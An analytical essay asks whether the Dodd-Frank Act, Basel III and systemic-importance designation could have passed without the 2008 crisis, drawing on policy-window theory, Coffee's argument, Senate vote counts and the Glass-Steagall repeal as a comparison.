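# Did the financial reforms after 2008 need a crisis to pass?

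## What passed after 2008, and what a focusing event is

The financial crisis of 2007–09 began with losses on American mortgages and grew into the worst recession since the Great Depression. In the roughly three years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments agreed on three large changes to financial regulation: the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States, the international bank standards known as Basel III, and an official procedure for naming the firms whose failure could endanger the financial system. Their sponsors presented all three as answers to the crisis, but whether the reforms could have passed without a crisis is less clear. A similar question comes up in debates about AI, where a "warning shot" is an alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that people expect to persuade governments to act.

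### The three reforms

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act largely along party lines, and President Obama signed it on 21 July 2010. Lux, Mistry and Sapozhnikov (2025), in *An Overview of the Dodd-Frank Act and its Evolution*, rank it as the biggest overhaul of American financial regulation since the reforms that followed the Great Depression. Goodwin, in *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010*, groups its main provisions under supervision, bailouts and consumer protection. To improve supervision, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US regulators that watches for risks to the whole financial system. It also pushed over-the-counter derivatives, which are privately traded contracts on the value of another asset or rate, towards central clearinghouses, and it barred banks from trading for their own profit (the "Volcker Rule").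 To avoid more bailouts, it gave the government legal power to close or restructure large, failing non-bank financial firms outside ordinary bankruptcy (a "resolution authority"). To protect consumers, it set up a consumer bureau and made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay.

Basel III is an agreement among supervisors that is not binding until member countries write it into their own rules. It was negotiated by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which had members from 27 jurisdictions in 2010. The agreement mainly concerns capital, roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The deal in the committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) raised the common equity requirement from 2% to 7% of risk-weighted assets, including a new buffer, with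 a phase-in that ran to 2019. Basel III also introduced international liquidity standards, one of which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive thirty days of severe stress. Some of its tools are macroprudential, meaning they aim to keep the whole financial system stable and not only single firms. One example is an extra buffer that national authorities can require when credit is growing too fast.

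Systemic-importance designation is an official finding that a firm's failure could endanger the financial system, and it subjects the firm to stricter rules. It responds to the worry that some firms are "too big to fail", which means that creditors lend to them at lower interest rates because they expect a government rescue. In the United States, FSOC can designate a firm that is not a bank. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) restates the legal test, which requires two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, to find that the firm's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The firm then comes under Federal Reserve supervision. Large bank holding companies needed no vote, because tougher standards originally applied to any with more than $50 billion in assets. Internationally,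 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, took on designation together with the Basel Committee. The FSB's *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) named 29 global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. These banks had to have plans in place by the end of 2012 for their own failure, and banks on the 2014 list would have to start holding extra capital in 2016.

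### From the subprime losses to the first G-SIB list

The first companies to fail were lenders that specialised in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. McBride, in *The U.S. Financial Crisis*, counts more than twenty-five that declared bankruptcy in February and March 2007. The chronology in the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012) starts in April 2007 with the largest such bankruptcy.

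| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2007 | New Century, the largest US subprime lender, files for bankruptcy |
| 9 August 2007 | The French bank BNP Paribas halts withdrawals from three investment funds |
| March 2008 | JPMorgan Chase buys the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, with $30 billion of Federal Reserve financing |
| 7 September 2008 | The US government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
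| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for the largest bankruptcy in US history |
| 16 September 2008 | The Federal Reserve lends the insurer AIG up to $85 billion |
| 14 October 2008 | The US Treasury says it will buy capital in financial firms through its $700 billion rescue programme, TARP |
| 2 April 2009 | Leaders of the G20 group of large economies, meeting in London, announce plans for stronger international regulation |
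| 21 July 2010 | Obama signs the Dodd-Frank Act |
| 12 September 2010 | Central bank governors and heads of supervision settle the core of Basel III |
| 4 November 2011 | The FSB publishes the first list of G-SIBs |

Lehman went bankrupt seventeen months after New Century. In that time, regulators and central banks dealt with a series of failures and one very large rescue, but none of the three reforms passed. Dodd-Frank was signed twenty-two months after Lehman's bankruptcy. International work started faster. The Basel Committee announced a strategy to address the lessons of the crisis on 20 November 2008, about nine weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. Heads of government were also pressing for reform, and the Basel Committee (2010) described Basel III as fulfilling a mandate from the G20's Pittsburgh summit of September 2009.

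### Streams, windows and punctuations

Political scientists have studied for decades why a proposal that has sat around for years suddenly becomes law. The most common starting point is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which grew out of interviews with people in American health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces Kingdon's idea to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably.

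Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. They may notice one because a statistic worsens, an existing programme works badly, or something dramatic happens. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists have worked out. The politics stream covers who is in office, what interest groups want, and how elected officials read the national mood. The streams develop largely independently. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a change can pass. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in promoting a proposal, look for such periods and try to attach their proposal to whatever problem is getting attention.

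On this account, a financial crisis acts directly on only one stream. It makes the problem hard to ignore, but somebody still needs to have a proposal ready and the votes to pass it. American politics also changed seven weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, when voters elected Obama and enlarged the Democratic majorities in Congress. The crisis probably contributed to that result, so it is hard to say how much of Dodd-Frank came from the crisis and how much from the election.

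Windows of opportunity close, often quickly. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* reports that public interest in gun laws generally fades within a month of a mass shooting. Everyone involved knows this, so supporters of a change hurry, while opponents try to delay it until the alarm has worn off and people have started to consider the drawbacks. In 2011 the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee's secretariat, urged governments to complete the work on financial reform "when the crisis is still fresh in people's minds", in *Financial regulatory reform*, a chapter of its annual report. This is decent evidence that reformers believed their window would close, but weaker evidence that they were right, since people who want a reform have every reason to call it urgent.

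Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium describes policy as long stretches of stability broken by short bursts of large change. In quiet times, specialists settle most questions in groups called subsystems. For bank capital, that would be supervisors, a few legislators and the banks' own experts. Many subsystems can work in parallel, and each tends to protect its existing arrangement. A president and a legislature can attend to only a few subjects at once. When bad news brings a subject to their attention, the specialists lose sole control of it and the rules can change greatly in a short time. Gava (2016), in *Financial regulation and agenda dynamics*, argues that the global financial crisis disrupted the usual handling of financial regulation in roughly this way. But the theory also allows pressure to build inside a subsystem and produce change without an outside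 shock. That possibility should be taken seriously for Basel III, because supervisors negotiated its details among themselves.

### Was 2008 a focusing event?

Kingdon called the dramatic push a "focusing event" and used the term loosely. It could be a disaster, a policymaker's personal experience, or a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in 1997. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he argues for excluding symbols and personal experiences, because neither happens at a definite time and place.

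Birkland defines a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one geographical area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. It is called potential because nobody can tell how much attention it will get until some time afterwards.

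How 2008 scores depends a good deal on where one draws the edges of "the crisis".

The 2008 financial crisis was rare by any interpretation, and its harm is undisputed. In *Remarks on Signing the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, Obama (2010) cited eight million lost jobs and tens of millions of people whose homes and retirement savings had lost much of their value.

Whether the crisis was sudden is more debatable. Within ten days, the government seized Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman failed and AIG needed rescuing, which is very sudden for finance. But the longer crisis developed gradually. People following the mortgage market had watched it deteriorate since early 2007, and foreclosure figures had alarmed some analysts before the recession began.

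The same split applies to who knew what, and when. Most of the public and most of Congress learned of Lehman's bankruptcy filing on the same morning. The Federal Reserve had publicly signaled strain in bank funding in August 2007, when it announced that banks might have unusual needs for cash, but hardly anyone outside finance would have known what to make of the announcement.

The definition also requires the harm to be concentrated. The 2008 crisis fails this part, or meets it only on a reading so broad that it excludes very little. The losses reached households across the United States and banks across Europe. One could point to a "community of interest", such as Wall Street firms or subprime borrowers, but a community that includes tens of millions of savers is not much of a restriction.

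This failure probably doesn't matter for how much attention the crisis attracted. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) applied the same definition to COVID-19. They judged the pandemic rare and harmful, but not sudden or confined to one area, and found that American officials knew of it before the public did. Yet in data going back to 1995, it shifted attention in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* more than SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu had. An event can therefore miss half of Birkland's definition and still dominate the agenda. So it seems reasonable to leave out concentration and define a focusing event as any sudden, uncommon and harmful event that policymakers and the public learn of at the same time and that puts a problem on the agenda. The events of September 2008 meet this definition.

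Concentration may matter more for what people conclude from an event. The financial crisis had no single location, unlike an oil spill, which has a ship, a coast and a company. Goodwin describes members of Congress who blamed mortgage standards, opaque securities, deregulation or the regulators themselves. With that many explanations available, the crisis could not determine the contents of Dodd-Frank, which had to come from proposals people had ready or could write quickly.

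The longer crisis of 2007–09 fits better in the scheme of DeLeo and colleagues, who sort events by how fast signs of trouble build up and how long the effects last. They put COVID-19 among the crises that are both fast and long, and suggest that such a crisis opens several policy windows instead of one. Laws passed during the crisis mostly bring relief, and attempts to prevent a repeat come later, if at all. They name recessions as another kind of event to study this way. The American record after Lehman looks much like this: TARP in the autumn of 2008, emergency money for carmakers that December, a $787 billion stimulus in February 2009, and only in July 2010 a law meant to prevent the next crisis. Their account would also explain how Congress could still pass such a law twenty-two months after Lehman, long after a single bad week would normally have dropped out of the news.

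Birkland's rule of thumb is that the effects of an event show up within two years. Dodd-Frank became law eight weeks before the second anniversary of Lehman's bankruptcy, and the core Basel III agreement came three days before it. The first G-SIB list came more than a year after that anniversary.

### What "required a crisis" can mean

People who say that the reforms required a crisis may have any of three claims in mind.

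1. *Any reform at all.* Without a crisis, nothing of the kind would have passed, even in a weak form.
2. *Reform this strong.* Without a crisis, nothing as strong as what actually passed would have passed.
3. *Reform by 2010.* Without a crisis, nothing this strong would have passed by 2010, though it might have passed later.

If the first claim is true, so are the other two, but the reverse doesn't hold. Evidence that a modest oversight council was likely to pass in calm times would undermine the first claim without affecting the claims about strength and timing. The first two claims also need a time limit, perhaps a decade or two, because another crisis will eventually happen anyway.

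All three claims are about whether a crisis is necessary for a reform, meaning that the reform cannot pass without one. Most findings on focusing events concern whether an event is sufficient, meaning that reform passes whenever one occurs, and they mostly show that it is not. School shootings dominate the political agenda but seldom lead to new laws. Birkland writes that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but that change is not guaranteed. These findings do not show whether reform can pass without an event.

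An event that was enough to get a law passed is easily mistaken for one the law needed. DeLeo and colleagues mention the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill was enough to end the deadlock, given the Congress of the time and the years of earlier argument, but that doesn't mean the law needed it. A smaller spill, an election, or another few years of negotiation might also have ended the deadlock.

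Bird flu is a more useful case because policymakers acted before any disaster. As human cases slowly accumulated in the 2000s, they changed the liability rules for vaccines and the way public health emergencies are managed, and the pandemic they feared never came. So some kinds of reform don't need a catastrophe. But DeLeo and colleagues add that changes made before an event tend to prepare for the hazard and seldom overhaul the system that produces it. If finance works the same way, the first claim looks doubtful and the second looks fairly plausible.

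### How to test a counterfactual about one case

Nobody can rerun 2008 without the crash. There are still three sorts of evidence that should move one's estimate.

Proposals that stalled before the crisis are the most direct evidence of whether the reforms needed one. If nobody had suggested an oversight council or higher capital requirements before 2008, the reforms depended on the crisis for the ideas as well as the votes. If such proposals existed, it matters how close they came to passing, who stopped them, and whether support was growing. Comparing the early drafts with the final text also gives some evidence of how the crisis affected the strength of the reforms. However, a bill that failed in 2005 might have passed in 2015 without a crisis.

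Smaller shocks help show how large a crisis would have been enough to pass the reforms. Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, which gave regulators and legislators six months to react before Lehman failed. If serious reform made progress in those months, a shock well short of a global collapse might have been enough. Congress had passed nothing like Dodd-Frank by September, but that is weak evidence that it never would have without a worse crisis, because large financial laws take longer than six months even when everybody is in a hurry.

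We can test whether the reforms needed a crisis by checking how often legislatures pass comparable laws without one. The comparison has to be with laws that tighten financial rules over the objections of the firms concerned, because the case for needing a crisis is about those laws. Congress has passed major laws that relaxed the rules without a financial crisis. It partly repealed the Glass-Steagall Act, the Depression-era separation of banking from other financial business, in 1999, and it loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018.

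The answer may also differ by reform. Dodd-Frank had to get through a divided Congress in public view, while Basel III came from a committee of supervisors that had been revising bank capital standards for years. Such a committee may need a much smaller shock to act, at least to make modest changes.

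## The view that only a crisis could have passed the reforms

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the fullest argument that reform had to wait for a crisis. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) replies to scholars who distrust laws passed after market crashes and want fewer of them. Coffee grants that such laws are often flawed. But if legislators can beat the financial industry only after a crash, he argues, discouraging laws after crashes would prevent nearly all reform.

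The introduction to *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* claims that for three hundred years, legislators and regulators have been able to overcome the industry's resistance and adopt comprehensive reform "only after a catastrophic market collapse". Because Coffee's claim is about comprehensive reform, a small reform passed in a year without a crisis would not disprove it. The argument therefore bears mostly on whether reform as strong as Dodd-Frank needed a crisis, and much less on whether any reform did.

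### Why the industry usually wins

Coffee builds on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a new rule would cost each of ten banks $500 million a year and spare each of 100 million households $100 a year in expected losses from financial crises. The rule would cost $5 billion a year and save $10 billion, so it is worth having. But each bank has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while no household has reason to spend more than a few minutes defending it. A household also gets the benefit whether or not it helps, so most will leave the work to others. Olson called such a public a "latent group", and Coffee puts investors in this category.

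Pension funds, unions and trial lawyers often speak for investors. Coffee thinks they are unreliable allies on systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others, because rules against it may mean less lending and fewer jobs. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, adds that virtually everyone on the left and right likes easy money. In Coffee's view, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac survived the crisis despite their part in it because most of Congress wanted mortgages to stay easy to get.

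The structure of Congress makes the imbalance worse. A bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, and in the Senate it usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 members to end debate. The two chambers then have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it. Opponents can stop the bill by winning at any one of these stages. Kus (2016) points out in *Dodd-Frank* that American parties also have weak control over their own members, so a single legislator in the right position can hold up a bill that most of Congress wants.

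Coffee argues that a crisis temporarily changes this. The public is angry and already paying attention, so it is easier to organise, and an ambitious politician can build a reputation by organising it. Coffee calls such people "political entrepreneurs", and they are similar to Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. When the anger fades, the industry regains its usual advantage, and Coffee expects it to win back much of what it lost.

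Coffee's American examples are the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which followed the crash of 1929; the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened corporate accounting rules after Enron and WorldCom collapsed; and Dodd-Frank itself. The oldest example, Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, fits poorly. Parliament passed it in June 1720, before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed that autumn, though Coffee describes it as an infuriated Parliament's reaction to the bursting of the South Sea Bubble. Coffee also notes that the company supported the act as a way to get rid of competitors, which looks more like an organised firm getting what it wanted during a boom than a legislature responding to a crisis.

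The mechanism also describes a legislature that answers to voters, so it carries over poorly to Basel III.

### From the White House plan to the Senate

The Obama administration's plan, published on 17 June 2009, proposed the oversight council, the consumer agency and federal registration for hedge funds. Thirteen months later the final law was still close to this plan and in some ways tougher, as MPR News' *Congress sends Obama sweeping Wall Street bill* (2010) reported. That was a surprisingly good result for the reformers, because many bills get weaker in Congress and the financial industry was lobbying hard to weaken this one.

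The Volcker Rule's ban on banks trading for their own profit had very little support at first, so its history is useful for judging the effect of public anger. Woolley and Ziegler (2011) trace that history in *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States*. In January 2009 the Group of Thirty, a private policy forum headed by the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, called for limits on such trading by large banks. Volcker proposed the idea to Congress in February, without success. The White House plan gave it little space, and in October the *New York Times* described Volcker as nearly alone in proposing it.

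That same month Goldman Sachs and other investment banks announced large bonuses. White House polling then showed that the public thought Obama was too close to Wall Street. In December Obama decided to back the ban, over the objections of Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and the economic adviser Larry Summers. By late February 2010, leaks suggested that the administration was backing away again. Then in April the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, charged Goldman Sachs with fraud. Two senators soon proposed a stricter version of the ban, and many elements of their version ended up in the law.

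This fits Coffee's mechanism well, although the anger that moved the bill came partly from later events. Bonuses and a fraud case renewed it a year or more after Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008. These events probably couldn't have done so without the crisis, since the bonuses were a scandal because taxpayers had just rescued the banks.

The industry had also lost standing. Kus reports that Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill, said the big banks had lost most of their influence in Washington because of the crash. *Dodd-Frank luminaries look back with pride, forward with determination* (Powell, 2020) covers an anniversary event at which Frank and Christopher Dodd, who had chaired the Senate Banking Committee, told similar stories. Dodd remembered a meeting with bank executives who wanted to discuss the proposed consumer agency and their own pay. Frank recalled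 that most Republican members had told their leaders they did not want to have to vote against the bill. Both men were praising their own achievement, and nearly all Republicans did vote against the bill, so their memories should be treated with some caution.

The lobbies' behavior at the time is better evidence. Woolley and Ziegler found that few industry groups opposed the goal of monitoring systemic risk while Congress was writing the law, because after 2008 nobody could plausibly say that market discipline was enough. From early on, the groups concentrated on fighting the derivatives and consumer protection measures. One lobbyist said of the consumer agency, "our goal is to kill it".

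Reform also needed someone to organise the public. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition started in June 2009, eventually united more than 250 consumer groups and unions on about $1.5 million a year. Powell cites a figure of $300 million for the industry's lobbying in 2009. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small advocacy groups had much more success against the industry than existing theories predict, which they attributed to the groups keeping reform in the public eye. Olson's theory would predict an easy win for the industry. Volcker and Elizabeth Warren, the Harvard law professor whose earlier proposal became the consumer bureau, look like Coffee's political entrepreneurs, though they owed much of their prominence to the White House.

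Financial reform never held the public's attention the way health care did, so the picture of an enraged majority forcing Congress to act is a bit too simple. Woolley and Ziegler show this with news coverage and Google searches, and they note that *Time* magazine's graphic of the major events of 2010 left out Dodd-Frank. People were furious about bailouts and bonuses, but few had a view on how banks should clear their derivatives. That left lobbyists and individual legislators a lot of room to settle the details.

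### Sixty votes

The House passed its bill on 11 December 2009 on a party-line vote. Passage was harder in the Senate, where the Democrats were left with 59 seats, one fewer than they needed to end debate, after the Republican Scott Brown won the late Edward Kennedy's Massachusetts seat in January 2010. The Senate passed its first version on 20 May by 59 votes to 39, after narrowly winning two procedural votes that required 60, according to Roll Call's *Senate Hands Reid Major Win on Wall Street Reform Bill* (2010). Four Republicans (Brown, Susan Collins, Olympia Snowe and Chuck Grassley) voted for it, and two Democrats (Russ Feingold and Maria Cantwell) voted against.

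By July the bill's supporters had no votes to spare. The Democratic senator Robert Byrd had died, Feingold still thought the bill too weak, and Grassley had turned against it. On 15 July the Senate ended debate by 60 votes to 38, with Brown, Collins and Snowe supplying the last three votes (Talking Points Memo, *Senate Dems Clear Key Hurdle On Wall Street Reform*, 2010). Dodd said afterwards that the bill "would not have happened without them" (Harsch, *Senate passes Wall St Reform bill in cliffhanger 60-39 vote*).

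Support had a price, both in the Senate and earlier in the House.

| Whose support or consent | What the bill's sponsors conceded |
|---|---|
| Scott Brown | They dropped a $19 billion levy on big banks and let banks put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds |
| A senator whom Frank did not name | They loosened the rule that firms selling packaged mortgages must keep some of the risk |
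| Pro-business House Democrats | They exempted companies that use derivatives in their ordinary business from parts of the early draft |
| Community banks | They left banks with less than $10 billion in assets to their existing supervisors for consumer protection |
| Car dealers | They exempted dealers from the consumer bureau's oversight |

The last change to the text was to remove the levy, and Packham, in *Senate passes Dodd-Frank reform*, names Brown's hesitation as one of the main reasons. The mortgage concession may have done more damage. Frank said in 2020 that the exception had swallowed the rule.

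The deal with the community banks fits poorly with Coffee's argument, which works best if the industry acts as one bloc. Small banks had worked hard to distance themselves from the large ones. They stopped opposing the consumer bureau once the sponsors limited its reach to banks above $10 billion, and Kus thinks this split greatly helped get the bureau into the law. Reformers could in principle divide an industry this way in a calm year, but Frank told the small banks that they had not caused the abuses and would not be penalized for them. It is hard to see what argument he could have used instead without a crisis to blame on someone else.

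At least one late change strengthened the bill. Blanche Lincoln, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, faced a more liberal challenger with union backing in the Arkansas primary. She responded with a tougher proposal on derivatives than either chamber had drafted, which would have forced banks to move all their derivatives trading into separately funded subsidiaries. The final deal let banks keep interest-rate and currency contracts in-house but made them move most other kinds. The crisis led Congress to write a strong law, but much of its content then depended on luck, including a primary that had little to do with the crisis.

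### Why the law stopped short of a redesign

Congress did less than one might expect if a crisis can suspend the industry's veto. Woolley and Ziegler find it hard to think of a time since the Second World War when the United States was as ripe for institutional change. Yet by their count Dodd-Frank created one new agency, abolished one old one, and otherwise mostly gave existing regulators new powers or moved powers between them. Some economists wanted to break up the largest banks and cap their size, but Congress soundly rejected amendments along these lines. Even the fight over the new oversight council was largely about definitions and how much authority the Federal Reserve would have.

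They explain this by what they call two-tier politics. Both parties tried to stay on good terms with the financial elite while answering grass-roots groups that were angry with it. The Democrats had to satisfy unions and consumer advocates, and the Republicans had to placate the Tea Party, a populist movement that rejected the elite consensus on financial policy. The upper tier was very stable. Obama kept the Bush administration's emergency measures, and Geithner, who as head of the New York Fed had handled the crisis alongside Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson, succeeded Paulson.

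The White House was cautious because it saw the big financial firms as necessary for managing the crisis and did not want to disrupt them further while markets were fragile. So a financial crisis weakens the industry's power by wrecking its reputation, which is the effect Coffee's mechanism relies on, but also strengthens that power by making the government more anxious to keep the largest firms alive and cooperative.

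Woolley and Ziegler conclude that the shock, though severe, was not enough to completely discredit the leading institutions or break up old coalitions. This probably supports Coffee's view on the strength of the reforms, because if the worst crash since the 1930s produced only this much, a quiet year would very likely have produced less. But it also suggests that some parts of the law needed the crisis less than others. A council of existing regulators, which most of the industry could accept, would have been much more likely to pass in normal times than the Volcker Rule.

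### The crisis or the election?

The vote counts depended on the 2008 election as well as on the crisis. Before the election, the president was a Republican and the Democrats had 51 senators, counting two independents. Even with the few Republicans who later supported Dodd-Frank, they would have been well short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. No matter how angry the public was, a bill that nearly all Republicans opposed could not have passed that Senate.

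Coffee partly concedes this. In the introduction to *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, he acknowledges that the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 had to wait for Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration, more than three years after the crash. He later wrote that reform comes after a crisis when the Democrats are the dominant party in Congress. On that view, reform needs both a crisis and a favourable election.

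The election might not have been enough by itself, judging by a fairly close precedent. Bill Clinton took office in 1993 with 57 Democratic senators and 258 Democrats in the House, not far from Obama's numbers. The main banking law of the next two years, the Riegle-Neal Act, made it easier for banks to expand across state lines. Congress also added some protections for people with high-cost mortgages, but it passed nothing like Dodd-Frank. In the opposite case, a Republican House and a narrowly Democratic Senate passed Sarbanes-Oxley almost unanimously after the accounting scandals, and George W. Bush signed it.

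In these two cases, a scandal led to a tough law without a Democratic landslide, while Democratic control without a crisis did not produce one. Two cases are thin evidence, and the 1993 case is imperfect because Congress had tightened bank rules shortly before, after a wave of failures among savings banks. Still, they suggest that the crisis mattered more than the election.

The crisis may also have decided the 2008 election, as Campbell (2010) argues in *The Exceptional Election of 2008*. Presidential elections without an incumbent tend to be close. Since 1868, 46% of them have been near dead heats, compared with 14% of those with an incumbent running. John McCain was slightly ahead in polls taken after the party conventions. Campbell calls the Wall Street meltdown in mid-September the "game changer" that tipped the race to Obama. Suzanna Linn and colleagues (2009) similarly suggested that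 McCain would have won without the crisis.

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz (2009) disagreed, pointing to eight forecasts presented on 29 August 2008, before the collapse. On average, they predicted that Obama would win by 6 to 7 points, and he won by a little over 7. The forecasters already had evidence that favoured Obama, including a slow economy, an unpopular war and a Republican president with an approval rating of about 31%. McCain's lead in early September could easily have been the temporary lift that candidates often get from a convention.

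Hillygus and Henderson (2010), in *Political Issues and the Dynamics of Vote Choice in 2008*, have better evidence than either side of that exchange, because they could follow the same voters through the crash. They used a panel of more than 2,700 adults, most of whom answered questions in early September, before Lehman failed, and again in October and after the election. In October, 79% gave the same answer as before when asked which candidate they trusted more on the economy. Obama's lead on that question grew from about 4 points to about 15, but only 16% of voters changed their voting intention in any way between early September and election day, including undecided people who made up their minds. Hillygus and Henderson conclude that the collapse had only a minor effect, because most people had already chosen. *The economy and the dynamics of the 2008 presidential campaign*, which uses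 a different survey, also found that the timing of the key shifts did not fit a simple economic explanation.

The crash's effect on the election may have been slightly larger than "minor" suggests. In the panel, Obama won over 6% of McCain's early September supporters and lost fewer than 1% of his own to McCain. If McCain started with around 45% of voters, undoing those switches would cut Obama's margin by 4 or 5 points, leaving him narrowly ahead. Undecided voters also moved towards Obama. Some of these people would have switched without a crash, so Obama would probably still have been the favourite, though not a safe one.

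All of this concerns only the shock of September 2008. The recession had begun in December 2007 and grew out of the same mortgage losses. Some of the voters who had settled on Obama by early September were presumably reacting to this earlier, slower part of the crisis. If "the crisis" means everything from the first subprime failures onwards, it helped the Democrats more than comparing the periods before and after Lehman's collapse can show.

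A President McCain would have faced the same public anger and almost certainly a Congress still controlled by Democrats, who had held it since 2007. Frank said that all the major regulators Bush had appointed agreed with the basic outlines of Dodd-Frank, so some law on systemic risk seems likely under McCain too. The consumer bureau, which Republicans and most of the industry opposed, would have been much less likely to be created.

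In the Senate, even a small effect of the crisis on voters could have changed the outcome. Al Franken, a Democrat, won his Minnesota seat in 2008 by 312 votes out of nearly three million, and in July 2010 the bill had exactly the 60 votes it needed. Without Franken, Dodd would have had to find one more Republican. Grassley had voted for the bill in May and might have come back for a further concession, so if the Democrats had done slightly worse in the election, the most likely result would have been a weaker Dodd-Frank Act, passed somewhat later.

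## The view that a crisis was one possible trigger among several

Dodd-Frank owed a good deal to chance, and Peter Conti-Brown, who studies financial regulation at the Wharton School, thinks the same is true of most major American financial laws. In *Punctuated Coalitions*, Conti-Brown, Ohlrogge and Vanatta describe lawmaking as "in an important sense random" and argue that Congress acts when pushed by an outside event, such as a crisis, a scandal or an election. Conti-Brown and another co-author later developed this into what they call a coalitions-and-contingencies framework and applied it to seven laws passed between 1913 and 2020.

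Conti-Brown and his co-author begin with why the status quo in finance is hard to change. Banks, insurers and securities firms compete with one another, and so do the agencies that regulate them. Almost any new law will therefore hurt some firms and some regulators, all of them well placed to fight it. Congress prefers to leave things alone until an event makes that uncomfortable. The two authors don't think anyone can predict which events will do this, and their examples include a bank merger, a close election and a pandemic.

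Once Congress is paying attention, policy entrepreneurs supply the ideas, but Congress rarely enacts them unchanged. The House wanted a five-member commission to run the consumer agency that Elizabeth Warren had proposed. Bob Corker and other Republican senators suggested a bureau inside the Federal Reserve with a single director, and the Democrats put that in the law. Corker and 36 other Republicans then voted against the Senate bill. This also illustrates the framework's claim that coalitions are temporary and sometimes break up before the law they produced has passed.

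Conti-Brown agrees with Coffee that reform is hard to pass in an ordinary year, but they disagree about how large an event it takes to pass it. If a merger or an election can be enough, the case that the post-2008 reforms needed a financial collapse is much weaker.

### Citicorp, Travelers and the end of Glass-Steagall

The framework's best example is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Since 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act had stopped banks from combining with firms that mainly underwrote securities, which means selling new shares and bonds for the companies issuing them. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 also kept banks apart from most insurance business. By the late 1970s large banks wanted both barriers removed.

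Congress seriously considered removing or overhauling the rules about once every two years from 1979 to 1998, and failed each time. The Senate passed bills to loosen them by 89 votes to 4 in 1984 and by 94 to 2 in 1988, but both died in the House. On 30 March 1998 *Business Week* gave its view of the prospects for that year as "Fat chance". Banks, insurers and securities firms each had some business that was protected from competition by the others, and a bill that opened one industry's business to another gave the losers strong reason to block it.

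A week later Citicorp, the country's third-largest banking company, announced a merger with Travelers, a group that sold insurance and securities. The general counsel of Travelers had at first objected that the merger wasn't legal, but lawyers for Sandy Weill, who ran Travelers, found a way to do it under the 1956 act. The act gives a new bank holding company two years to sell or restructure any forbidden business, and the Federal Reserve can grant up to three more. Weill could therefore complete the merger first and try to get the law changed afterwards.

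Many commenters on the application urged the Federal Reserve Board to wait for Congress. The Board approved the deal in September 1998, replying in its *Order Approving Formation of a Bank Holding Company* (1998) that the grace period was open to any new bank holding company, whatever it owned.

Congress now had to change the law or make the new company, Citigroup, give up part of its business. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor who opposed repeal, writes in *Was Glass-Steagall’s Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that the deal "put a gun to the head of Congress". The Fed's figures suggest that Congress was under less pressure than that. The forbidden businesses made up less than 15% of the combined company's assets and less than 20% of its revenue, so Citigroup could have sold them and remained one of the largest financial firms in the world.

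The merger probably did more by turning Citicorp, which had opposed several earlier bills, into the leader of the campaign for this one. Even so, repeal nearly failed again. The House passed a bill by a single vote in May 1998, but the Senate never voted on it, largely because Phil Gramm objected to its rules on lending in poorer communities. Gramm became chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and wrote his own version in 1999. When talks between the two chambers stalled that autumn, he told Citigroup's chief lobbyist to have Weill call the White House. Weill phoned President Clinton that night, and within hours the negotiators had a compromise on community lending. On 4 November the bill passed by 362 votes to 57 in the House and 90 to 8 in the Senate.

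In Wilmarth's account, the merger overcame the last resistance to a change that was already well advanced. Regulators had been dismantling the old rules for years. From 1987, the Fed let bank holding companies underwrite some securities through special subsidiaries, and it kept loosening the limits. In 1997 and 1998, securities firms and insurers finally joined the big banks in asking for repeal, leaving community banks and insurance agents as the main defenders of the rules.

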